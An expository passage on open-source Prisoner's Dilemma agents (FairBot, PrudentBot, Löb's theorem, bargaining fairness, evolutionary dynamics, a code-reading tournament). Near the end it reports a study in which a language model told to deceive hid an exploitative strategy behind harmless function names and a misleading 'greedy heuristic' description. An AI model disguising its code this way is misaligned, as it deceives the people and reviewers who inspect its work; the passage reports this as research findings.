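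The same problem can arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma if players can choose at random. Suppose your opponent offers to cooperate 99% of the time if you always cooperate. Accepting gets you 1.98 points on average and your opponent 2.01. Refusing leads to mutual defection and 1 point each. But if you would accept any offer that beats mutual defection, your opponent does better by offering less, since even an offer to cooperate 51% of the time is worth 1.02 points to you. LaVictoire's agent refuses such offers from an opponent that would have cooperated fully if that were the only way to get cooperation. He also noted that a program built to insist on the 99% deal would end up in mutual defection with some stubborn agents.

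### Bargaining without rewarding greed

Players can settle on a single deal by agreeing on what is fair. John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the two players in the game of plans toss a shared coin to choose between A and B, they average 2.5 points each, which is a gain of 1.5 each and a product of 2.25. Either plan by itself gives one player a gain of 2 and the other a gain of 1, for a product of 2. Nash's answer stays the same if you measure one player's points in different units, which matters because there is no common scale for comparing what two players want. But other theorists define fairness differently, so players may still disagree.

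Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other player also gets less than they would under the deal you consider fair. In his example, you think 12 points each is fair, the other player thinks 11 for you and 13 for them is fair, and you both get 8 if you can't agree. You would refuse the other player's deal, because accepting it would reward them for their view of fairness. But you could accept 10 for you and 11 for them, since you both get more than 8 and they get less than the 12 they would have got by agreeing with you.

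In the game of plans, suppose each player thinks their own favourite plan is fair. The first player will accept any outcome that gives the second at most 2 points, and the second will accept any outcome that gives the first at most 2. The best outcome they can both accept is 2 points each. They can reach it by rolling a shared die, assigning two numbers to plan A, two to plan B and two to mutual defection.

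Defecting a third of the time gives up the 2.5 that both players would get from a coin toss between the plans, but it leaves the second player with nothing to gain from insisting on plan B. If players who disagree always settled for the coin toss, the second player could get 2.5 by insisting on plan B and only 2 by agreeing that plan A was fair. With the die, the second player gets 2 either way.

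The second player has nothing to lose by insisting either, and a commenter pointed out that a spiteful player might do it just to make the first player lose a point. Yudkowsky's own version prevents this by reducing both players' scores with each concession. If you think 100 points each is fair, you might next accept 98 for you and 99 for them, then 96 and 98. A larger penalty discourages greed more, but it also wastes more points when two players honestly disagree.

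Proof-based agents can follow the version without penalties if they share a list of possible outcomes. For the first outcome on the list, each agent searches PA+1 for a proof that the other will accept it. For the second, it searches PA+2, and so on. Each agent skips any outcome it considers unacceptable. If the list for the game of plans is plan A, plan B and the die, the second agent skips plan A and the first skips plan B. Neither skips the die, and by Löb's theorem they both accept it.

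Fallenstein suggested a shared list because two agents that work through the outcomes in different orders may never look for the same deal in the same system. The agents therefore have to agree on the list before they start, and they also need a shared source of randomness. Two FairBots need neither, because they have only one deal to consider.

*Cooperative Oracles* generalises Yudkowsky's rule by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes it is willing to accept. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a related result in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, for players who are transparent enough to each other. They construct strategies that, if everyone adopts them, guarantee each player at least as much as it would get from the trade it likes least. They also argue that each player plausibly has its own reasons to adopt these strategies. In the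 game of plans, the strategies would guarantee each player 2 points, even if the players never agreed on which plan was fair.

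## Defecting against unconditional cooperators

CooperateBot cooperates whatever its opponent does. Defecting against it earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2, so the agent has to defect to pass its fifth test. FairBot gets only 2, because it cooperates with any opponent it can prove will cooperate. LaVictoire's Masquerade gets 3, but it first has to compare masks and work through a hierarchy of formal systems. PrudentBot is a shorter program that gets the same result. It checks how its opponent treats both PrudentBot and DefectBot.

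### Why the agent has to look at a third party

Barasz and colleagues proved in 2014 that if an agent examines only how its opponent treats it, and it achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. So a version of FairBot that examines this treatment more closely, without bringing in another program, cannot defect against CooperateBot and still achieve mutual cooperation with the original FairBot.

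The theorem is about programs that choose their moves by what PA can prove. Let X be such a program, and let Q be the statement "my opponent cooperates with me". X cooperates if some formula F(Q) is true, where F may combine "and", "or", "not" and □ (provability in PA) in any way, as long as Q appears only inside a □. FairBot's formula is simply □Q. The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does, so PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot".
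2. PA can check its own proofs, so it also proves that this proof exists. By FairBot's rule, it follows that FairBot cooperates with X, so PA proves Q when the opponent is FairBot.
3. PA proves Q when the opponent is CooperateBot too, directly from CooperateBot's code.
4. If PA proves two statements, it also proves that they are equivalent. Swapping one for the other inside F cannot change whether F is true.
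5. F therefore gives the same answer for both opponents. Since X cooperates with FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

Letting X's rule refer to X's own move as well doesn't help. Barasz and colleagues show that you can rewrite any such rule as a rule about the opponent's move alone. For example, suppose X cooperates if it can prove "my opponent cooperates if and only if I do". CooperateBot's half of that statement is always true, so the rule becomes "cooperate if I can prove that I cooperate", and by Löb's theorem X cooperates. The rule doesn't exclude CooperateBot because "if and only if" in logic compares only what the two players actually do, and here both cooperate.

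X needs to know what its opponent would do if X defected, and it can't learn this from a game in which it cooperates. But the opponent's code also determines how it would play against a program that does defect, and the simplest such program is DefectBot.

A program could avoid the theorem by defecting against any program whose code matches CooperateBot's, but like CliqueBot, it would fail if someone renamed a variable.

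### PrudentBot's two proofs

In pseudocode, PrudentBot is:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = cooperate"
    and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = defect":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

PrudentBot's matches go as follows:

- Against DefectBot, the first search fails, because a sound system cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. Both players defect and get 1 point each.
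- Against CooperateBot, the first search succeeds and the second fails, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot too. PrudentBot defects and gets 3 points.
- Against FairBot, the second search succeeds, because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can check that PA+1 has this proof. PrudentBot therefore cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. The proof for two FairBots starts from the same pair of statements, so Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation, worth 2 points each.
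- Against its copy, the second search succeeds because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The rest of the argument is the same as for FairBot, and both copies get 2 points.

PrudentBot also passes the remaining tests. A matching predictor that runs DefectBot's code defects in return, so the second search succeeds, and PrudentBot and the predictor cooperate by Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of this type respond only to an opponent's behaviour, so PrudentBot cooperates with an equivalent program written differently. It cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates with it, so no opponent can exploit it if PA is sound.

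### Why the second proof needs a stronger system

If PrudentBot searched for both proofs in PA, it would need to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot before it could cooperate with FairBot. PA cannot prove this because the proof requires the assumption that PA is consistent, which is an axiom of PA+1.

For the same reason, PA cannot prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. A PrudentBot that used only PA would therefore defect against both FairBot and a copy of itself.

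| PrudentBot's opponent | Result | System that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Both cooperate | PA |
| Exact copy | Both cooperate | PA |
| DefectBot | Both defect | PA+1 |
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates | PA+2 |

The last row needs PA+2 because it depends on a proof search in PA+1 failing. LaVictoire and colleagues note that for any two of the programs they define, some system in this sequence can prove how they play each other.

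PA+1 isn't always strong enough for PrudentBot's second search. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires PA+2, so PrudentBot finds no second proof and defects. Both players get 1 point. If PrudentBot used PA+2 for the second search, they would cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues point out that using a much stronger system in the second search lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe, because its safety depends on the first proof. Two PrudentBots that use different systems for the second search can still cooperate, because PA+1 is enough to prove that either of them defects against DefectBot.

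### The four programs against each other

The table shows how many points the program in each row gets against the program in each column. The last column shows the row program's average score if it is equally likely to meet any of the four.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
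| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot get the same number of points against everyone except CooperateBot. If c is the share of CooperateBots and d the share of DefectBots, and the rest are FairBots and PrudentBots in any proportion, the averages are:

- DefectBot: 1 + 2c
- FairBot: 2 − d
- PrudentBot: 2 − d + c

PrudentBot's lead over FairBot is therefore c. If there are no CooperateBots, the two programs tie, and the second proof only makes PrudentBot slower.

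If there are many CooperateBots, FairBot can even do worse than DefectBot. This happens when 2c + d is greater than 1, where c and d are the fractions of CooperateBots and DefectBots in the population. Suppose CooperateBots make up 60% of the population, DefectBots 10%, and FairBots and PrudentBots 15% each. DefectBot then averages 2.2 points, FairBot 1.9 and PrudentBot 2.5. PrudentBot never does worse than DefectBot, and it does better whenever the population includes any FairBots or PrudentBots.

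### When the population changes

An equal mix of programs may not last. In evolutionary versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, players with higher payoffs reproduce faster. Suppose each program's share of the next generation is proportional to its present share multiplied by its average points. Starting from an equal mix, the shares change as follows:

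| Generation | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 16% | 24% | 28% | 32% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 20.2% | 31.5% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% | 39.8% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 42.2% | 57.6% |

PrudentBot's advantage disappears along with the CooperateBots. By the tenth generation, almost every agent is a FairBot or a PrudentBot, they all cooperate with each other, and neither program is gaining on the other. PrudentBot has a larger share only because it scored higher in the early generations.

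In these games, each program can choose a separate move for each opponent. When agents play in groups of three, each has to make a single move towards both opponents, which creates a new problem. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011) offers a solution to a puzzle its author had posed about such a game.

In the puzzle, someone repeatedly draws three agents at random from a large population and shows each the others' code. An agent that defects gets 2 children. An agent that cooperates gives 3 children to each of the other two players and none to itself. The children use the same decision rule as their parent and replace it in the population. At first, the population contains only TDT agents and DefectBots. Any two TDT agents in a game make the same choice, so a TDT agent compares these numbers of children:

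| The other two players | If it cooperates | If it defects | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DefectBots | 0 | 2 | Defect |
| One TDT agent and one DefectBot | 3 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Two TDT agents | 6 | 2 | Cooperate |

In the second row, the TDT agents get 3 children each, but the DefectBot gets 8: 2 from its own move and 3 from each of theirs. When half the population are DefectBots, both types average 3.5 children. DefectBots reproduce faster than TDT agents when they are rarer than that and more slowly when they are more common, so the population settles at half and half. Without DefectBots, each TDT agent would have 6 children.

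The result is worse if defecting produces 200 children for the defector and cooperating produces 201 for each of the other players. DefectBots then end up outnumbering TDT agents by 100 to 1. With the original numbers, a three-player version of CliqueBot can drive out both types. It cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots, so it never gives children to other types. It gets 6 children when playing two other CliqueBots and 8 when playing two TDT agents.

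According to *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, TDT seems to fail here because success in the puzzle means long-term share of the population, but the agents care only about their immediate children. An agent with that goal is right to prefer 3 children to 2. If TDT agents cared about distant descendants, they would cooperate only when both of the others were TDT agents, and would then crowd out the defectors. They would have at least an even chance against CliqueBots, and would do better in a more varied population because CliqueBots defect against every other design.

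The post describes its solution as only approximate. Agents that expect the game to end soon, or that care much less about later generations, may not gain from this policy. The puzzle also depends on rewarding the agents with children. If they received ordinary points instead, the short-sighted policy would be best in the long run too.

One commenter suggested, without having checked it carefully, that farsighted agents might keep a stock of CooperateBots to defect against. Once the defectors are gone, PrudentBot averages 2 + c points in the two-player game, where c is the CooperateBots' share of the population, so it would gain by keeping some of them in the population. But it has no rule for doing this, and it defects against every CooperateBot it meets.

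### Bridge players and cold viruses

Barasz and colleagues consider the objection that PrudentBot's extra point seems to reward bad behaviour, and they ask whether FairBot's cooperation with a player that always cooperates might be a strength.

Binmore thinks a rational player should be able to take advantage of an opponent's bad play. He compares a theorist who assumes that everyone reasons as he does to a bridge expert who usually loses, then explains that he played correctly and would have won if the others had too. By this standard FairBot is flawed, because it can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate but still gives up a point by cooperating. Binmore considers any cooperation in the one-shot game irrational, but taking advantage of bad play does not require defecting against everyone. Defecting against a predictor that matches your move does not exploit it, because you get 1 point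 instead of 2.

Barasz and colleagues also describe a Prisoner's Dilemma against a cold virus. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus "cooperates" by remaining mild, when it could mutate and put you in hospital, where there would be a small chance of a full outbreak. You would "cooperate" by going out and spreading it. In the terms used here, the outcomes are:

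| | The virus stays mild | The virus mutates |
|---|---|---|
| You go out and spread it | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You stay at home | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cold viruses almost never mutate in this way, whatever you do, so the virus acts like CooperateBot. People don't feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

They call the example facetious but think it makes a serious point. Agents in the world don't come labeled, and things from viruses to governments can behave as if they had goals. You can describe almost any of them as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma if you imagine different enough circumstances. A rule requiring you to cooperate with all of them in return would be absurd.

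The cold virus is a weak example. Barasz and colleagues note that making people sicker usually gives the virus fewer chances to spread, so a real virus gives up nothing by staying mild. Few people care what happens to a virus, either, so the example doesn't show that you may treat a trusting person the same way. They say two changes would alter their answer. If the virus could predict what you would do and mutate accordingly, you might negotiate with it. If you cared about viruses about as much as you care about your friends' health, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. They say both conditions are far more likely to hold with people.

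### Gauthier and Danielson

Gauthier and Danielson disagreed about unconditional cooperators long before anyone wrote PrudentBot. Gauthier wanted to show that self-interest gives people a reason to be moral. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises Gauthier's argument that it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards people who are similarly disposed, because no other disposition you could practically have would serve you better with them. Gauthier also argues that once you have this disposition, it is rational to act on it.

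Gauthier's constrained maximiser also cooperates with people who would cooperate anyway. Danielson objected that Gauthier's argument gives no reason to do this, because you gain nothing by restraining yourself with an unconditional cooperator. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with those who make their own cooperation conditional.

Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains the difference with two merchants. The first follows Gauthier's rule and sells to everyone at a fair price. The second follows Danielson's and gives a fair price only to customers who bargain for it. Philipps also sets out how each rule responds to the four simplest rules an opponent could have:

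| Opponent's rule | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Match the other player's move | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Do the opposite | Defect | Defect |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |

Gauthier's rule depends only on the opponent's expected move, whereas Danielson's depends on the rule that produces that move. Philipps points out that you therefore cannot rewrite Danielson's rule as a response to expected moves alone. The theorem about third parties is a similar result for programs that rely on proofs. FairBot corresponds roughly to the constrained maximiser and PrudentBot to the reciprocal cooperator.

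Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster". Danielson defended it with an evolutionary argument. Exploiters live off unconditional cooperators, so anyone who supports unconditional cooperators indirectly supports exploiters. A society of reciprocal cooperators would push out both. Philipps, using an example from Gauthier, compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

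FairBot and PrudentBot can stand in for the two kinds of cooperator in a test of this argument. Suppose CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots each start with a third of the population, and a second population has PrudentBots instead of FairBots. If both populations reproduce as before, they look like this after five generations:

| Conditional program | CooperateBots left | DefectBots left |
|---|---|---|
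| FairBot | 15% | 32% |
| PrudentBot | Almost none | 11% |

Danielson is right that tolerating unconditional cooperators keeps defectors around for longer. But FairBots also drive out the defectors in the end, when about 11% of the population are still CooperateBots. A few new DefectBots could not spread in that population, because they would average about 1.2 points while everyone else got nearly 2. DefectBots would do better than FairBots only if more than half the population were CooperateBots.

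Philipps rejects the argument on moral grounds because, applied to people, it would allow a state to get rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis had nobody to attack. He concludes that Danielson has failed to derive morality from rationality. This conclusion counts against using PrudentBot as a model for treating people whose welfare the payoffs leave out, but it doesn't make PrudentBot's defection a mistake when the payoffs already include everything the agent cares about.

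In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson builds moral programs that outperform amoral ones in a tournament, but he hadn't always preferred reciprocal cooperation. In *The Visible Hand of Morality* (1988), he mentions having argued for a form of conditional cooperation over reciprocal cooperation in repeated games like Axelrod's. He also warns that nobody had yet tested reciprocal cooperation against the unexpected tricks players come up with in a tournament.

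### Does exploiting trust destroy it?

Philipps also doubts that Danielson's rule is the more rational one. When two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither can safely cooperate first, because each knows that the other would exploit an unconditional cooperator. They might do better to pass up a few chances to exploit others so that others can trust them.

He supports this with an example from the sociologist Max Weber. The department stores that spread in the United States offered goods at the lowest price they could, so customers didn't need to bargain. A merchant who gives everyone the fair price saves the time that bargaining takes.

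Danielson and Philipps each suggest a way for two reciprocal cooperators to avoid the deadlock. Danielson describes "selfsame co-operation", which means cooperating with anyone committed to the same principle towards you. Philipps proposes that two players who follow the same rule should cooperate by default if the rule doesn't determine their moves. PrudentBot doesn't need a special rule for this case. Two copies of it cooperate because of Löb's theorem, even though each would exploit CooperateBot. Players who can read each other's code can therefore still trust each other when both are willing to exploit unconditional cooperators. Philipps's point about time still applies, though, because PrudentBot has to find two proofs and FairBot only one.

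### Punishment by third parties

A program that reads PrudentBot's code can see that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and punish it for that. This can happen even in a single game whose result nobody else hears about.

A program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot will cooperate with FairBot and defect against PrudentBot, so FairBot gets 2 points against it and PrudentBot gets 1. If such programs make up a share t of the population and CooperateBots a share c, PrudentBot's average score is higher than FairBot's by c − t. FairBot is therefore the better choice if these programs outnumber CooperateBots.

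Philipps describes a similar punisher, which defects against anyone who follows Danielson's rule and cooperates with everyone else. He admits that this seems too sweeping, but suggests that punishers could specialise in suppressing particular rules if players with other rules supported them.

Barasz and colleagues show that programs can reward or punish any feature of another program's code, so no program is best against every opponent. They don't expect odd punishers like TrollBot, which rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot, to arise naturally. But people commonly punish those who fail to cooperate. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) report laboratory and field evidence that people do this even when they meet only once, in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. This makes it risky to assume that nobody will punish PrudentBot, though it doesn't show that people would punish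 someone specifically for defecting against an unconditional cooperator.

People who think defection should be punished might also prefer PrudentBot to FairBot. Danielson quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who argued that a social contract keeps cooperation stable only if its members punish every defection and treat anyone who doesn't join in the punishment as a defector. CooperateBot never punishes anyone, so it counts as a defector under this contract, and FairBot would be at fault for cooperating with it.

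### Losing a possible partner

PrudentBot can also mistake a conditional cooperator for an unconditional one. Suppose an opponent matches PrudentBot's move but cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot finds no proof that this opponent defects against DefectBot, so it defects, and they get 1 point each instead of the 2 each they would have got if PrudentBot had cooperated. PrudentBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with the FairBot that uses PA+1, because that FairBot's code is harder to analyse.

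PrudentBot can also cooperate when it would do better to defect. Suppose an opponent defects against DefectBot but cooperates with every other agent, whatever that agent does. PrudentBot cooperates with this opponent and gets 2 points, when it could have had 3 by defecting. An opponent's move against DefectBot is only an imperfect guide to what it would do if PrudentBot defected.

Some opponents would cooperate if PrudentBot did, but PrudentBot defects against them because it cannot prove that they defect against DefectBot. Defecting is the better policy only if more than half of these opponents would cooperate whatever PrudentBot did. The same threshold applies to an agent that cannot tell CooperateBot from a matching predictor. If mutual cooperation paid each player 2.8 points instead of 2, defecting would be better only if more than nine tenths of these opponents would cooperate unconditionally.

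## Testing the agent against other opponents

PrudentBot cooperates only after proving both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It passes all five tests, but those tests use only a few opponents. Barasz and colleagues designed several stranger programs to find out whether any agent could do best against every opponent.

### Three opponents that limit PrudentBot

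| Opponent | When it cooperates with you | PrudentBot's points | The most any program can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrollBot | PA proves that you cooperate with DefectBot | 1 | 3 |
| JustBot | PA proves that you cooperate with FairBot | 2 | 3 |
| WaitFairBot | PA+K is consistent and proves that you cooperate with it | 1 | 2 |

TrollBot defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot finds no proof that TrollBot cooperates, so it defects too. TrollBot also defects against every other agent that passes the fourth test, since passing requires defecting against DefectBot. To get 3 points from TrollBot, a program has to cooperate with DefectBot and defect against TrollBot. Compared with PrudentBot, it gains 2 points in each game with a TrollBot and loses 1 in each game with a DefectBot, so it gains points overall only if there are more than half as many TrollBots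 as DefectBots.

For any agent X, you can write a similar spoiler that cooperates with every program except X. X gets at most 1 point against it, while any other program can get 3 by defecting. So no agent can get the highest possible score against every opponent. Luca Anderlini and David Canning reached similar conclusions in the early 1990s about players who can read each other's programs.

The problem remains if you allow only programs that base their moves on proofs. Barasz and colleagues show that if two such programs ever make different moves against another program of this type, then for each of the two, some proof-based opponent cooperates with it and defects against the other. So neither program does at least as well as the other against every opponent.

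JustBot makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent because both check how the opponent plays against FairBot, even when the opponent is actually playing JustBot. PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, so it also proves that JustBot cooperates with PrudentBot. JustBot also defects against DefectBot, as FairBot does, so PrudentBot cooperates with JustBot and both get 2 points.

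A program that compares text can do better. Suppose it cooperates only with the exact code of FairBot. JustBot finds a proof that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it. The program defects because JustBot's code is different, and gets 3 points. PrudentBot can't exploit JustBot this way because it responds only to behaviour. JustBot and FairBot would therefore tie in a ranking based on play against proof-based opponents, even though only JustBot is exploitable.

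WaitFairBot has a number K built into its code. It follows FairBot's rule in the system PA+K, with the added condition that PA+K is consistent. If PA+K is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the condition never changes WaitFairBot's move, but it makes the move harder to predict. A proof that WaitFairBot cooperates also proves that PA+K is consistent, so it requires a stronger system than PA+K.

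PrudentBot searches PA for a proof that its opponent cooperates. It never finds one for WaitFairBot, so they both defect. If it searched PA+4 instead, it would cooperate with a WaitFairBot whose K is 3, but not with one whose K is 4. Barasz and colleagues state that every proof-based agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot whenever K is large enough, but they only outline the proof.

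A useful definition of the best agent may still exist. One open idea is an agent that cooperates if some formal system proves both that its opponent is unexploitable and that the opponent cooperates with it. Such an agent would defect against CooperateBot and JustBot, because both are exploitable.

### When more computing power leads to a worse result

WaitFairBot defeats agents that can't reason far enough. In Gary Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem, the agent does badly because it can reason further than its opponent.

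The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the agent now has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program, so it has to reason about the program in some shorter way. Before choosing, the agent can learn the prediction by running the predictor's program.

Suppose the agent does this and then makes whichever choice pays more:

1. If the predictor has filled box B, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only box B pays $1,000,000.
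2. If the predictor has left box B empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking only box B pays nothing.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever it finds.
4. The predictor can work this out without running the agent's program, so it leaves box B empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that can't run the predictor's program could reason that the prediction depends on its choice, and take only box B. If the predictor predicts this, the weaker agent gets $1 million. Against a matching predictor in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stronger agent would get 1 point and the weaker one 2.

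This is awkward for TDT, whose logical nodes stand for outputs that the agent doesn't know yet. Once the agent has calculated the prediction, it knows what the prediction is. It could ignore that knowledge and keep to the policy it would have chosen beforehand, much as an FDT agent pays the driver once it is safely home. But then it needs a rule for how much to calculate before it settles on a policy.

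FairBot avoids the problem because it never looks for the best reply to a known move. Critch's theorem allows the two players to have different search limits. If both limits are above the theorem's threshold, a FairBot with a huge limit still cooperates with a predictor that searches only much shorter proofs and cooperates if it finds one showing that FairBot will cooperate.

### PrudentBot with a limited search

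PrudentBot's results assume that it can find proofs of any length. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that searches only proofs of up to k symbols and plays opponents with the same limit. It still defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

PrudentBot has difficulty checking how its opponent treats DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof of up to k symbols that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. This can always be proved by going through all the candidates one by one, but the proof may be longer than k symbols. The original PrudentBot solves a related problem by using PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that once searches have limits, the only remedy is a larger limit.

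Some proof searches fail, but their failure can't be proved within the same length limit. A small program gives an example. It searches for a proof of up to k symbols that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. So the search fails and the program defects, but its defection can't be proved within k symbols, because the program would have found that proof.

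It may be easier to prove that FairBot's search fails. That depends on how long a proof must be to show that the system has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length must be at least some fixed positive power of n, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough.

| Opponent | PrudentBot's points if the proof is too long | If the proof fits |
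|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 |
| Exact copy | 1 | 2 |

If the proof is too long, PrudentBot would defect against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues matched it with, including itself, so its scores in this table would be the same as DefectBot's. A builder could give the check on DefectBot a larger limit, but Duclaux and colleagues don't test this.

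They do settle a match between FairBot and its mirror image, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length, and the same swap turns FairBot's code into its mirror image's. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other. No opponent can exploit FairBot, so FairBot must be the one that defects, and it gets 3 points. The proof checker Lean has verified their results, using about 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by language models.

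### A tournament with readable source code

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong and published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. The 21 entries were written in the programming language Scheme. Each program received its opponent's source code and could run it before making a single move. It played each of the other 20 programs once and never played a copy of itself. Programs could use random numbers and timers. A program that took longer than about ten seconds got no points, and its opponent got at most 1. The scores are consistent with the payoffs used here.

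The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. A reader then ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

| Entry | What it did | Tournament score | Average of 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.5 |
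| selbram | Defected against everyone | 34 | 36.2 |
| Quinn | Cooperated only with unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.1 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.1 |
| HonoreDB | Tested its opponent against a defector | 23 | 26.4 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Looked for particular words in the code | 20 | 24.2 |

The other thirteen entries scored between 24 and 34 in the tournament.

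Luck explains much of the original ranking. Three of the entries always cooperated and should have done equally well, but they scored 24, 26 and 28. The winner cooperated with only one of its 20 opponents, though it would cooperate with four on average. The chance of it cooperating with at most one is about 7%.

In the repeats, the two best programs defected against almost everyone. A program that always defects gets 1 point from each of its 20 opponents and 2 more from each one that cooperates. If you ignore games that ran out of time, selbram's average score implies that about eight opponents cooperated with it. One reader checked the programs that cooperated with selbram's in the original tournament and concluded that all but two would have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. One entrant had noticed before the deadline that their own program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against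 itself, but didn't bother to change it.

Readers suggested that many people wrote something very simple because few knew Scheme or had much time, and that those who tried harder mostly prepared for other clever programs. One entrant with a more complicated program said it failed to exploit the simple programs partly because it was designed to trick the complicated ones. Selbram, whose program copied its opponent's simulated move if the opponent passed a further check, had expected to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them.

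The prize also changed the game, because a player who wants to finish first gains from lowering other players' scores, and the payoff table doesn't include that gain. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting so that opponents that simulated it would run out of time. The wait didn't raise its own score but could lower the opponent's by a point.

HonoreDB's entry came closest to PrudentBot. It simulated its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise copied the opponent's simulated move. HonoreDB had cut it down at the last minute because of bugs and left out some obvious safeguards. The program ran out of time against Quinn's program and cooperated with selbram's, which defected.

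The tournament is weak evidence against agents that read code. A working PrudentBot would correctly defect against a program that moves at random, because it could not prove that the program cooperates.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write programs for such games in seconds. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand these programs. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct. When they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it still got 84%. Models made more mistakes on strategies that used random numbers.

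The researchers then had the model Kimi-K2 play against itself. They gave each player one of three goals: to score as highly as possible, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where it helped. Each player wrote a Python program, which played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The researchers repeated this whole process ten times for each pairing.

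They also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid with a red coin and a blue coin. A player gets 1 point for taking either coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

Cooperative players, deceptive players and players simply told to score highly all generally scored best against cooperative players. The latter two types exploited the cooperative players to some extent, but the cooperative players' losses were moderate. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs and found the most attempts at exploitation among the deceptive players, who were also the only ones to use feints at all often. The cooperative players mostly wrote defences against their opponents' previous programs.

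One deceptive player in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It planned to hide this behind harmless-sounding function names and to describe the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". This could fool an agent that judges code by its appearance, but not one that proves what the code does.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of player would spread if higher scorers became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable. In the Coin Game, players told only to score highly took over the population.

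A separate experiment tested whether programs could recognise each other without having identical code. Without coordinating beforehand, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs. The two programs then played each other for 20 rounds. Over ten such games, the programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%). After rounds where both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 moves.

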